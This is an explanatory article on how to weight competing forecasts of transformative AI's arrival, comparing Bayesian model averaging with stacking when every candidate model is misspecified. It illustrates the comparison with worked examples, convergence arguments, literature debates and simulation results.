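# Forecasting transformative AI when none of the candidate models is true: posterior weights, stacking and the evidence for each

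## The forecasting problem and two ways to weight models

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced the idea in 2016, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Forecasts of when it will arrive, or how dangerous it will be, use methods from machine learning, growth economics, statistics and the study of expert judgement. These methods give very different answers, and probably none of them describes the process that will produce transformative AI. Anyone planning for it must therefore decide how much weight to give each answer.

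Statisticians have two well-developed rules for weighting models. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data. Stacking chooses the weights that make the mixture of models best predict data held back from fitting.

### Five kinds of forecast

Forecasts use different milestones, and the choice of milestone can matter as much as the method. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the authors checked.

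| Kind of model | What goes in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute compared with biological quantities | It takes estimates of the computation in a brain, a human lifetime or evolution, and projects when a developer could afford as much for training. | It assumes, without showing it, that a system trained with that much computation would have the abilities in question. |
| Economic growth models | In the simplest form, it takes past shifts to faster modes of production and counts how often the economy doubled between them. | It has no account of what causes the next shift, so the forecaster must judge separately whether AI will. |
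| Historical base rates | It treats the years or the effort spent on AI so far as failed trials and works out the chance that the next trial succeeds. | It ignores what existing systems can do. |
| Extrapolated capability trends | It takes measured performance over time, such as the length of task an AI can finish, and extends the curve. | It has no place for a breakthrough or a plateau, and the step from the measure to an effect on society remains a guess. |
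| Pooled judgement | It takes the dates or probabilities that researchers or practised forecasters give and combines them. | It leaves most of the reasoning unstated, so nobody can test the assumptions one at a time. |

The best-known compute model is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra started from several biological quantities, including the computation a brain performs over a lifetime and the computation evolution performed to produce one. Each yields an estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative system, and the estimates range from about 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>52</sup> operations. Cotra weighted these estimates and combined them with projections of algorithmic efficiency, hardware prices and willingness to spend to get a distribution over the dates at which the training run becomes affordable.

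Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" use far less information. Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2). If every calendar year from 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, through 2019 counts as a failure, the chance for 2020 is 1/66, or about 1.5%. But the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson therefore used a family of rules that give a lower chance in the first year, and varied the start date and the definition of a trial.

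Growth models require a similar choice. The version based on the economist Robin Hanson's history of growth requires a distribution for the wait between shifts in growth, and a fat-tailed one makes the predicted date of the next shift much later. GATE, a more elaborate growth model from 2025, combines a forecast of AI capability with a macroeconomic model of automation. Among trend models, a prominent recent series is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by the time a skilled human needs) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

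*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) compares several of these forecasts for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Its figures date from January 2023 and are now out of date, but they show how widely forecasts can differ. Biological anchors had a median of 2052 and a 47% chance of arrival by 2050. Semi-informative priors had a median after 2100 and an 11% chance of arrival by 2050. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests, had a median of 2043 and a 60% chance of arrival by 2050.

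Some of that gap comes from different definitions. Samotsvety's forecasters were predicting when a machine could pass for human under hostile questioning while competing against a person in the top 5% with experts on call. A system could pass that test of ability years before the economy changed. But definitions cannot explain the whole spread, which runs from the 2040s to beyond the end of the century. The gap has not closed over time either, because judgement-based forecasts have moved earlier. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median was 2039 in the Epoch review and about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. A pure base-rate model's forecast cannot move earlier in this way, because progress that falls short of the milestone counts only as more failed trials.

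### Putting the models on one scale

Models this different can be compared once each is reduced to a probability distribution over outcomes. Biological anchors, for example, puts 8% on transformative AI arriving by 2030, 39% on 2031–2050, 31% on 2051–2100 and 22% on later or never. Here, "model" means any explicit procedure that produces such a distribution.

To illustrate the measures, suppose two models forecast whether each quarter will bring a new record on some AI benchmark. Model A fixes the chance of a record at 0.8. Model B has one parameter, the chance of a record, which is either 0.2 or 0.6. Its prior (its starting probabilities) gives each value a probability of 0.5. The first two quarters each bring a record, and the third does not.

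The *marginal likelihood* is the probability a model gave to the observed data, averaged over its prior for its parameters. Model A has nothing to average:

- A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128
- B: ½ (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + ½ (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.088

A model's *posterior weight* is the probability, given the data, that it is the true one on the list. If A and B have equal prior probabilities, A's weight is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.088) = 0.59 and B's is 0.41.

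The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better. Model A scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 when a record comes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 when none does, so the log score penalizes confident misses heavily.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average log score lost by forecasting with one distribution when another is true. If the real chance of a record is 0.7, forecasting with A loses an average of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.028 per quarter. Both models would then be *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of their parameters matches the process. An equal mixture of their forecasts, 0.8 and 0.6, would match it exactly, which is the basic reason for mixing false models.

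*Held-out data* are observations that the analyst leaves out when fitting a model and then uses to score it. If we hold out the third quarter and fit B to the two records, the value 0.6 becomes nine times as probable as 0.2, and B's chance of no record is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. B happens to give the actual outcome the same probability, 0.44, when we hold out either of the other quarters. Model A has nothing to fit, and gives the three actual outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2.

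### The two formulas

Write $y$ for the observed data, $\tilde{y}$ for a future observation, $M_1, \dots, M_K$ for the candidate models and $\theta_k$ for the parameters of model $k$. BMA then forecasts with

$$p(\tilde{y} \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\tilde{y} \mid M_k, y)\, p(M_k \mid y),$$

where the posterior weights and marginal likelihoods are

$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(y \mid M_j)\, p(M_j)}, \qquad p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\, d\theta_k.$$

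In the benchmark case, A's forecast for the fourth quarter is still 0.8, and B's is 0.53 after three quarters of data. BMA gives 0.59 × 0.8 + 0.41 × 0.53 = 0.69.

Stacking skips the question of which model is true and chooses the weights directly. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended an older method for combining point predictions to whole distributions. With the log score, their weights are the ones that maximise

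$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left( w_1 q_{i1} + w_2 q_{i2} + \dots + w_K q_{iK} \right),$$

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Here $q_{ik}$ is the probability that model $k$, fitted to all the other observations, gives to observation $i$, so every observation takes a turn as the held-out one. For the benchmark models this means finding the $w$ that maximises 2 ln(0.8*w* + 0.44(1 − *w*)) + ln(0.2*w* + 0.44(1 − *w*)). The answer is 0.81 for A and 0.19 for B, and the mixture's forecast for the fourth quarter is 0.75.

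Three observations are too few to produce trustworthy weights, but neither A's posterior weight of 0.59 nor its stacking weight of 0.81 is a mistake, even though both come from the same two models and the same data. The posterior weight is the probability that A generated the records, assuming that one of the two models did. The stacking weight is A's share in the mixture of the two forecasts that best predicts a quarter left out of the fitting, so it doesn't mean that A has an 81% chance of being true.

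*Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) contrasts the two approaches by their payoffs. If a decision maker earns one point for naming the true model and nothing otherwise, the expected payoff from naming a model is its posterior weight. Stacking replaces that payoff with the predictive score of the mixture. If the true model is on the list and the priors are right, the two approaches coincide, because no other weights can beat the Bayesian model averaging (BMA) mixture on expected log score.

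Two practical differences follow from the formulas. The first is how sensitive the weights are to the prior within each model. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, with a bell-shaped prior of scale 10. That prior is already almost flat over the range, so widening it to 100 hardly affects the model's predictions. Yet the change cuts the model's posterior probability by a factor of about ten, because the marginal likelihood falls when the prior puts more probability on values the data rule out.

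The two methods also differ when near-copies enter the list. If an analyst lists model A twice under two names and gives all three entries equal priors, the posterior weight on A's forecast rises from 0.59 to 0.74 with no new evidence. Stacking's best mixture doesn't change, because a copy makes no new mixture possible. AI forecasts often share parts. Cotra's 2022 personal forecast, for instance, reuses the biological anchors model with revised inputs. An analyst could correct the BMA weights by giving related models smaller priors, but would first have to decide how related they are.

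### When the true process is not on the list

Whether BMA's posterior weights have a sensible interpretation depends on how the list of models relates to reality. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three situations in their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994).

In the *M-closed* setting, one of the candidate models is the true process, but nobody knows which. Suppose a friend takes one die from a bag that holds a four-sided, a six-sided and a twenty-sided die, rolls it repeatedly behind a screen and calls out the numbers. There are three candidate models, one for each die. One of them is exactly right, and more rolls make it easier to tell which.

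In the *M-complete* setting, the forecaster can conceive of the true process but leaves it out of the candidate models for convenience. For example, a cyclist could calculate a ride's time from the gradient of every hill, the wind and the weight of the bicycle. For everyday use, the cyclist compares two rules of thumb instead, and can check them against the full calculation.

In the *M-open* setting, the true process is not among the candidate models and nobody can write it down. For example, parents who wonder what work their newborn will do at forty get one answer from family history and another from national employment figures, but nobody could produce the full model that would settle the question.

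*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not entirely agree on how to separate M-complete from M-open. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, uses "M-open" for every case in which the true model is missing, and considers this the more realistic setting for economics in general.

AI forecasting belongs in the M-open class even on the narrow definition. Every model in the table above deliberately omits something that plainly matters. The real process depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, investment decisions, laws and the contribution of AI systems to AI research, and no one can write down a distribution for all of that and believe it is the true one. An experienced forecaster's considered judgement could serve as the equivalent of the cyclist's full calculation, and so make the problem M-complete, only if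 the forecaster trusted it completely. In that case, the forecaster would simply use it instead of averaging models. Yao makes the same point about reference models generally, arguing that anyone who can build a good one probably has no need to average anything.

### Why M-open does not settle the weights

One might conclude that stacking should replace posterior weights. Yao and colleagues come close to saying so, and describe BMA as flawed in the M-open setting. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, restates an older and stricter view from Bernardo and Smith, that assigning probabilities to the models "does not make sense" outside the M-closed setting. If everybody agrees that all the models are false, each one's probability of being true is zero, and there is nothing to update. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* raises the same difficulty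 about choosing priors for models known to be wrong.

Steel replies that the prior can express belief about which models would be "useful proxies for" the real process. Many people who put weights on AI forecasts would probably describe what they are doing this way. But the reply helps less than it seems to, because Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the probability of the data *if the model is true*, and "this model is a useful proxy" implies no particular probability for any data.

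Posterior weights are easier to defend without the claim that one of the models is true. *Principles of Bayesian Inference Using General Divergence Criteria* explains that Bayesian updating within a false model still targets the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the real process in KL divergence. Posterior weights across false models can be read similarly, as evidence about which single model on the list is closest, and they usually concentrate on that model as data accumulate. That is worth knowing, but a planner choosing among AI timelines usually needs to know which mixture of models predicts best.

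A 2019 *Rejoinder*, part of a dispute over leave-one-out cross-validation, calls the distinction between M-open tools and M-closed tools "illusory". That seems partly right. Neither formula depends on which setting holds, and an analyst can compute both sets of weights on any data and see afterwards which mixture forecasts better. BMA is not guaranteed to be optimal in the M-open setting, but this doesn't show that it will forecast worse than stacking on a given problem, or by how much.

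An analyst who accepts that the problem is M-open still has to say what the weights will be used for. Clyde and Iversen (2013), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, treat models as actions open to a decision maker, whereas BMA treats them as possible states of nature. The weights then depend on the decision maker's utility function, so a firm that cares about arrival by 2030 and a pension regulator that cares about arrival by 2070 could reasonably weight the same five models differently.

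The harder obstacle is the lack of data. Both formulas need outcomes $y$, and for transformative AI the only outcome so far is that it has not happened. Such evidence moves posterior weights very little. For example, the 2023 probabilities of arrival by 2030 were 8% for biological anchors, 6% for semi-informative priors and 28% for Samotsvety. If we ignore the difference in milestones and start each at a weight of one third, 2030 passing without an arrival would change the weights to 36%, 36% and 28%. Stacking does worse on a single observation, because it would put all the weight on semi-informative priors for a 94% probability of no arrival, compared with 92% for biological anchors.

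Stacking needs many scored forecasts, so using it here requires scoring the models on a *proxy outcome*, such as benchmark results or investment over the next year or two. This assumes that models which predict the proxy well will also predict the distant event well. Yao warns that a model good at short-range forecasts is not necessarily good at long-range ones. He suggests scoring models at the range that matters, but those scores do not yet exist for an event that may be decades away.

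## What theory proves about posterior weights and stacking

If outcomes were so plentiful that nobody needed a proxy, posterior weights would almost always settle on a single model as outcomes accumulated, while stacking weights would settle on the best mixture. Both results hold even when every model on the list is false. Much of the argument over what they imply is in the published version of the stacking paper, *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018), which *Bayesian Analysis* printed with 17 comments and a reply.

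### Two wrong models

In a simple example, an event has a true probability of 0.5 on each of a series of independent trials. Model A always gives it a probability of 0.2 and model B always gives it 0.75, so both are wrong. Neither model has parameters to fit, and the two start with equal prior probabilities.

Suppose the event happens on 50 of the first 100 trials. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.75/0.2 = 3.75, and each failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125. The posterior odds are therefore

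$$3.75^{50} \times 0.3125^{50} \approx 2{,}780 \text{ to } 1 \text{ for B.}$$

BMA then forecasts a probability of 0.75 for the next trial, although the event has happened exactly half the time.

A mixture with weight *w* on A forecasts *f* = 0.2*w* + 0.75(1 − *w*). Its log score on the 100 trials is 50 ln *f* + 50 ln(1 − *f*), which is highest at *f* = 0.5. Setting *f* = 0.5 gives *w* = 0.25/0.55 = 5/11, so stacking gives A a weight of 5/11 and B a weight of 6/11. Leaving out a trial doesn't change the models' forecasts here, because they have no parameters to fit.

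Other results that a true rate of 0.5 could easily produce lead to very different weights:

| Successes | Posterior odds | BMA forecast | Stacking weight on A | Stacked forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 65 to 1 for A | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 7 of 10 | 318 to 1 for B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 45 of 100 | 90 to 1 for A | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 50 of 100 | 2,780 to 1 for B | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
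| 55 of 100 | 690 million to 1 for B | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Both rules are unstable on ten trials. By 100 trials the stacked forecast has steadied, but the posterior still swings from one model to the other. It favours A, the worse model, whenever the event happens 46 times or fewer, which is about 24% of the time.

Equal weights would forecast 0.475 whatever the data, and on average they would beat stacking until there were roughly 400 trials. This example favors equal weights because the true rate happens to lie near the midpoint of the two forecasts. Still, estimating weights from few observations always adds error, whether or not the best mixture is much better than an equal one.

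### Why posterior weights settle on one model

Write $p^*$ for the true process and $p_k(y_i)$ for the probability that model $k$ gives to observation $i$. For models without parameters, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(M_j \mid y)}{p(M_k \mid y)} = \log\frac{p(M_j)}{p(M_k)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p_j(y_i)}{p_k(y_i)}.$$

If the observations are independent draws from $p^*$, the law of large numbers applies to the sum. The average of its terms approaches their expected value, which is the difference between the two models' KL divergences from the truth:

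$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p_j(y_i)}{p_k(y_i)} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_k) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_j).$$

So if model $j$ is closer, its odds grow exponentially with $n$, and any fixed prior odds eventually stop mattering. In the example, A's divergence is 0.223 per trial and B's is 0.144. Over 100 trials, the gap of 0.079 adds up to 7.93, the natural logarithm of 2,780.

The mixture's own performance appears nowhere in this calculation. A comparison of the probabilities that the two methods give to the whole data set makes the reason plain:

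$$\text{BMA: } \sum_{k} p(M_k) \prod_{i} p_k(y_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Stacking: } \prod_{i} \sum_{k} w_k\, p_k(y_i)$$

The BMA formula assumes that one model generated every observation and that only its identity is unknown, so more data can only help to identify that model. The stacking formula instead mixes the models' forecasts at each observation. Minka (2002) drew this distinction in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, in response to a benchmark comparison in which BMA came last. Minka calls BMA "soft model selection" and argues that methods that actually combine models work by enriching the set of hypotheses.

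Models with parameters need an extra step, because the posterior inside each model must first concentrate around the parameter value closest to the truth. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that this can fail even when the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of that value, and prove that the posterior does concentrate under further assumptions. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* points out that their theorem gives no rate of convergence and allows for several equally close values.

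The same collapse can happen within a single model. A posterior with several peaks may mean that no single parameter value generated the data, but with enough data the posterior still concentrates on one peak. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (2020) works out an example in which stacking the separate peaks predicts better than exact Bayesian inference.

Posterior weights do not converge on one model when two are equally far from the truth. Suppose B's forecast were 0.8, exactly as far from 0.5 as A's. Each trial would be equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by four, yet 55 successes in 100 would produce odds of about a million to one for B. Near-ties take many trials to resolve. With the original pair, B needs roughly 1,000 trials to lead in about 98% of repeated experiments, because the random part of the log odds is so large. When all the models are false, a posterior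 weight close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that one is much better than its rivals.

BMA has a guarantee that holds even when none of the models is true. With equal priors on *K* models, it gives the whole sequence at least 1/*K* of the probability that the best model gave it. If BMA forecasts one outcome at a time and updates after each, its total log score can therefore trail the best model's by at most ln *K*, whatever process produced the data. For five models that is 1.6 in total, which is trivial over a long record. With 50 successes in 100, BMA trails B by 0.69, while the best mixture beats B by 14.4. An analyst can therefore rely on BMA to do nearly as well as the best single model, but needs another method to benefit from the models' errors offsetting one another.

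This is now a standard reason for replacing posterior weights. For example, *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) replaces them with stacking in a system where a language model generates the candidate models and there is no reason to expect any of them to be true.

### Why stacking settles on the best mixture

For any fixed set of weights, the law of large numbers also applies to the mixture's log score:

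$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p_k(y_i) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{E}\left[\log p^*(Y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\Big(p^*, \sum_k w_k\, p_k\Big).$$

The first term on the right is the same for all weights, so in the limit, maximising the score minimises the mixture's divergence from the truth. The weights lie in a closed and bounded set, so the argument extends from fixed weights to the best-scoring ones. *Simulation-based stacking* (2023) proves both steps for mixtures of approximate posterior distributions. Stacking can put all the weight on one model, so in the limit it cannot do worse than the best single model on the list.

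If the models have parameters, an analyst must score them on held-out data, or the most flexible model will look better than it is. In *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, Le and Clarke (2016) prove that the average leave-one-out loss approaches the expected loss on a new observation for squared, absolute and logarithmic loss. Their proof assumes a fixed list of models, a fixed number of parameters, independent outcomes and limits on how extreme the outcomes can be.

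The usual theorem for stacking also assumes that a true distribution exists, even if it is unknown. Le and Clarke define M-open more strictly than Bernardo and Smith do, as the case where nobody can even conceive of a true model, and say that the convergence is then undefined.

The most demanding condition for a forecaster is that the scored data must resemble the outcome of interest. In their reply to the discussants, Yao and colleagues say that the observations need not be independent but should be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Leave-one-out scoring treats each past observation as if it were the next one. If future circumstances will differ in a known way, the analyst can reweight the past observations. Suppose half of past benchmark results came from small AI systems but only a tenth of future ones will. Each small-system result should then get a weight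 of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each of the others a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Reweighting works only if the past data include some examples of the future circumstances.

For time series, the analyst can score forecasts made only from earlier data, rather than leaving out one point from the middle of the record. Even then, unless the process is stable, the average score over past periods may not match performance in the next one. Yao and colleagues accept that real data will contain trends that no model includes, so asymptotic results "can only be considered as provisional".

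Philip Dawid, one of the discussants, prefers guarantees that don't involve a true process. Work on "prediction with expert advice" has produced forecasting strategies whose average score approaches that of the best candidate in hindsight on any sequence of outcomes. Dawid asks whether stacking could meet that standard. A proof that it does would remove one philosophical worry about the M-open setting. But the proof would apply only to the sequence the analyst scores, so it wouldn't show how benchmark forecasts relate to the arrival of transformative AI.

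A record that contains only one kind of outcome is especially uninformative. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a blog post, gives the example of a rare disease. After testing hundreds of healthy people and finding no cases, a researcher still doesn't know how far the rate is from zero, and using those observations to represent future ones ignores the possibility of a case. In a similar coin-tossing example, Yuling Yao found that stacking gives all the weight to one model whatever the sample size. The record for transformative AI also contains only one kind of outcome, so more years without an arrival won't necessarily make the stacking weights less extreme.

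Even with ideal data, the best mixture may be poor. In an example from Merlise Clyde, the candidate models are bell curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, but the true distribution is a bell curve centred on 42. BMA ends up putting all its weight on the curve centred on 8, and stacking can do no better. In the two-model example, if the true rate were 0.9, stacking would give B all the weight and forecast 0.75. If every AI timeline model omits the same important cause of delay, no set of weights will correct the omission.

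### Prior widths and duplicated models

The previous section gave an example in which widening a parameter's prior from 10 to 100 cuts a model's posterior probability by a factor of about ten. An approximation to the marginal likelihood explains the figure. When the prior is nearly flat over the values that fit the data,

$$p(y \mid M) \approx p(y \mid \hat\theta, M) \times p(\hat\theta \mid M) \times \sqrt{2\pi}\, s,$$

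where $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting value and $s$ is the uncertainty about it that the data leave. Widening the prior changes only the middle term. A bell-shaped prior of scale 10 has a density of about 0.040 near its centre, compared with 0.0040 for one of scale 100. Stacking weights barely change, because they depend only on the models' predictions.

The penalty makes sense if the prior expresses what the modeller believed, because a model that spread probability over a huge range of outcomes predicted the data less sharply. It is a problem when the modeller chose a wide prior simply to avoid taking a position. *(This is not by Andrew)* (2017), a blog post on the hazards of vague priors, observes that marginal likelihoods use the entire prior, including "silly parts" of the parameter space. This particularly affects comparisons between models from different disciplines. A growth economist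 may put a very wide prior on an elasticity while a machine-learning researcher puts a narrow one on a scaling exponent, and part of the resulting gap in posterior weight will reflect those habits.

Making a model's prior ten times wider imposes a constant penalty of 2.3 on its log odds, which matters less as data accumulate. If two models differed by 0.079 per trial, as A and B do, about 29 extra trials would offset the penalty. With only a handful of outcomes, the choice of prior could decide the ranking.

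However, sensitivity to priors does not seem to be the main reason BMA predicts worse than stacking. Christopher Franck tested versions of BMA that use part of the data to train each prior before comparing the models. The training made the prior matter less, but none of these versions predicted substantially better than ordinary BMA. Franck's simulation had only 50 repetitions, but the result fits the derivation above, since BMA with better priors is still a method for identifying one model.

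Duplicated models also matter most when data are scarce, because copies multiply only a model's prior odds. Before any trials, two copies of A alongside one of B give A's forecast two thirds of the weight. After 50 successes in 100 trials, it would take about 2,780 copies of A to give its forecast as much total weight as B's. With enough data, the model closest to the truth gets nearly all the weight however many copies its rivals have, but AI timelines are much closer to the case with no data.

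Adding copies of a model leaves the stacked forecast unchanged. Le and Clarke prove the corresponding result for point predictions, where the stacking error depends only on the range of predictions the models can jointly produce. But the individual weights lose their meaning, because if B appears twice, its 6/11 can be split between the two entries in any proportion. Statisticians correct BMA for related models by giving them smaller priors, called "dilution" priors.

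### The Bayesian replies

When one of the models is true and the priors are right, BMA is the best method, and stacking can forecast less accurately on limited data. Suppose B is exactly right and the event happens on 70 of 100 trials. The posterior odds for B are about 10<sup>25</sup> to 1, and BMA correctly forecasts 0.75. Stacking fits the chance shortfall, so it gives A a weight of 1/11 and forecasts 0.70. The blog post on leave-one-out methods calls this kind of extra uncertainty "the price we pay for not trusting any model".

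McAlinn, Aastveit and West argue that BMA's poor results in other settings reflect misuse rather than a fault in Bayesian reasoning. If the analyst believes that a mixture might describe the data, it belongs among the candidate models. In the two-model example, we can add a model C in which every trial has the same probability of success, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.75, with all values equally likely beforehand. After 50 successes in 100 trials, the odds for C over B are about 400,000 to 1, and C forecasts 0.5, so ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same answer as stacking.

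C also behaves better on small samples. With 3 successes in 10 it forecasts 0.37, and with 7 it forecasts 0.61, while stacking forecasts 0.30 and 0.70. C's uniform prior keeps its forecast away from the extremes, and Yao and colleagues suggest priors on the stacking weights for the same purpose. They agree that a larger model containing the separate ones is preferable when somebody can build it, but defend stacking as a practical tool for models that different people have already fitted separately. Most AI timeline models were fitted that way. A joint model of brain-sized computation, economic growth and benchmark trends would have to specify how each affects the others, which nobody knows.

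Where the two sets of weights differ, they can show how to start enlarging the list of models. Marco Ferreira considers a model with a posterior probability near 1 and a much smaller stacking weight. It is probably the closest model on the list, but it must be missing something that another model captures. Plotting each model's forecasts over time may show that this model does better than the other on 95% of observations and very badly on the rest, or that the better model changes with conditions.

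Another proposal is tempering, which slows Bayesian updating by raising the likelihood to a power η below 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Grünwald and de Heide (2018) recommend it in their *Invited discussion* of the stacking paper. In the two-model example, η = 0.1 reduces odds of 2,780 to 1 to 2.2 to 1. With any fixed η above zero, tempering delays the collapse onto model B but does not prevent it.

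SafeBayes, Grünwald and de Heide's tempered method, is meant to deal with a problem that also affects stacking. They describe a simulation where the correct curve is a flat line at zero. Half the points lie exactly on the line and the other half scatter around it, but every candidate model wrongly assumes the same amount of scatter everywhere. The models are polynomials of increasing complexity, up to degree 30. With 50 data points, BMA put nearly all its weight on very complex models and produced a very inaccurate curve. Stacking made the same error, but less severely, and SafeBayes stayed close to the flat line. Stacking caught up with SafeBayes at about 80 points and BMA at about 120. Grünwald and de Heide kept only the runs that passed a stability check for stacking, which they acknowledge could bias the comparison.

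They call the cause *hypercompression*. A model's forecast averages the distributions given by many parameter values, and that average can be closer to the truth in KL divergence than any one of those distributions, even if each describes the process badly. The model then gets a good log score but predicts the average outcome badly. SafeBayes chooses η with a modified score that does not improve when bad distributions are mixed.

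This result matters for forecasts of dates because few planners need the full probability distribution that the log score evaluates. They are more likely to use a median year or the chance of arrival by 2035, and weights that are best for the log score may not be best for those quantities. Yao and colleagues reply that stacking works with other scores and that an analyst should choose one that suits the purpose. This answers the objection as long as the analyst knows the purpose when choosing the weights.

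Stacking has a Bayesian justification, which builds on Clyde and Iversen's view of choosing weights as a decision. The expected utility of a set of weights depends on the true predictive distribution, which is unknown, so they approximate that utility with leave-one-out scores. Le and Clarke proved that the approximation becomes exact in the limit for M-complete problems.

A weighted sum of distributions may not be the best way to combine forecasts. Winkler, Jose, Lichtendahl and Grushka-Cockayne point out that mixing different well-calibrated forecasts usually gives one that is too wide. They would instead average the quantiles, such as the dates by which each model gives transformative AI a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. Suppose two timeline models give bell-shaped distributions centred on 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. An equal mixture has two peaks and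 a standard deviation of about 11 years, while averaging the quantiles gives a single peak at 2050 and a standard deviation of 5 years. But in their supporting example, forecasters see different samples from the same process, so their disagreement is mostly noise. AI timeline models assume different processes, and the narrower forecast would hide that difference.

*Bayesian predictive synthesis*, which McAlinn, Aastveit and West propose, covers mixtures and many other rules as special cases. It treats each model's forecast as evidence for a decision maker who has beliefs about how the forecasts relate to the outcome. If $h_k$ is the distribution from model $k$, the combined forecast has the form

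$$p(y) = \int \alpha(y \mid z_1, \dots, z_K) \prod_{k=1}^{K} h_k(z_k)\, dz_1 \cdots dz_K.$$

The approach draws one value $z_k$ from each model's forecast, uses the function $\alpha$ to turn these values into a distribution for the outcome, and averages over all such draws. Stacking corresponds to an $\alpha$ that picks one of the values at random, with the stacking weights as probabilities. Other choices of $\alpha$ can shift the forecasts of a model that is always ten years too early, discount two models that share assumptions, or change the weights over time. McAlinn, Aastveit and West report that the approach improved on BMA and other pooling methods in macroeconomic forecasting.

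Economists could learn $\alpha$ from a long series of published outcomes. For transformative AI, the decision maker would have to supply most of it from judgement, including how biased each model is and how strongly the models depend on one another. The method makes those judgements explicit, so other people can dispute them, but it cannot estimate the biases or the dependence without outcomes.

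## Simulations in which the true process is left out

The convergence proofs describe what happens with unlimited data. Simulations can show how much data is needed before stacking beats BMA, because the researcher knows the true process and can draw new test cases from it. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues ran three such comparisons for their 2018 paper, judging each method by its average log score on 200 new observations.

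| Simulation | True process | Candidate models | Smallest samples | Larger samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves | Normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1 | Eight normal distributions with means 1 to 8 and standard deviation 1 | Stacking has no advantage when the sample is extremely small | Stacking wins |
| Single-variable regressions | Regression on 15 predictors | 15 regressions, each using one predictor | Stacking wins | Stacking wins, and BMA does no better than picking one model |
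| Nested regressions | Regression on the same 15 predictors | 15 regressions, using the first predictor, the first two, and so on up to all 15 | Stacking is unstable | Most methods settle on the true model, and BMA does much worse |

They repeated the bell-curve simulation 500 times and each regression simulation 100 times, with samples of up to 200 observations.

### When no candidate is true

In the bell-curve simulation, the curve centred on 3 is the single model closest to the truth, with a KL divergence of 0.08, compared with 0.18 for the curve centred on 4. BMA shifts weight to the closer curve slowly. It still puts more weight on the curve centred on 4 about 35% of the time with 15 observations, and about 8% of the time with 200.

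The best mixture puts roughly 60% of the weight on the curve centred on 3 and 40% on the curve centred on 4, and cuts the divergence to about 0.01. This mixture has the right mean but is slightly too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.11. Winkler and his co-authors point out that averaging the two curves' quantiles with the same weights would recover the true distribution exactly. That works here because the true distribution has the same shape as the candidates.

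The older form of stacking, for point predictions, estimated the mean just as well, but its full distribution was broad and oddly shaped. Many sets of weights give a mean of 3.4, including one that puts 66% on the curve centred on 1 and 34% on the curve centred on 8. A planner who needs the chance of an early arrival as well as a central date could not use those weights.

Yao and colleagues then fixed the sample at 15 observations and kept adding copies of the curve centred on 4. BMA's forecasts got worse with each copy, while stacking's hardly changed. In a typical sample of that size, the odds for the curve centred on 3 over the curve centred on 4 are only about 4.5 to 1, so five copies of the worse model outweigh the better one.

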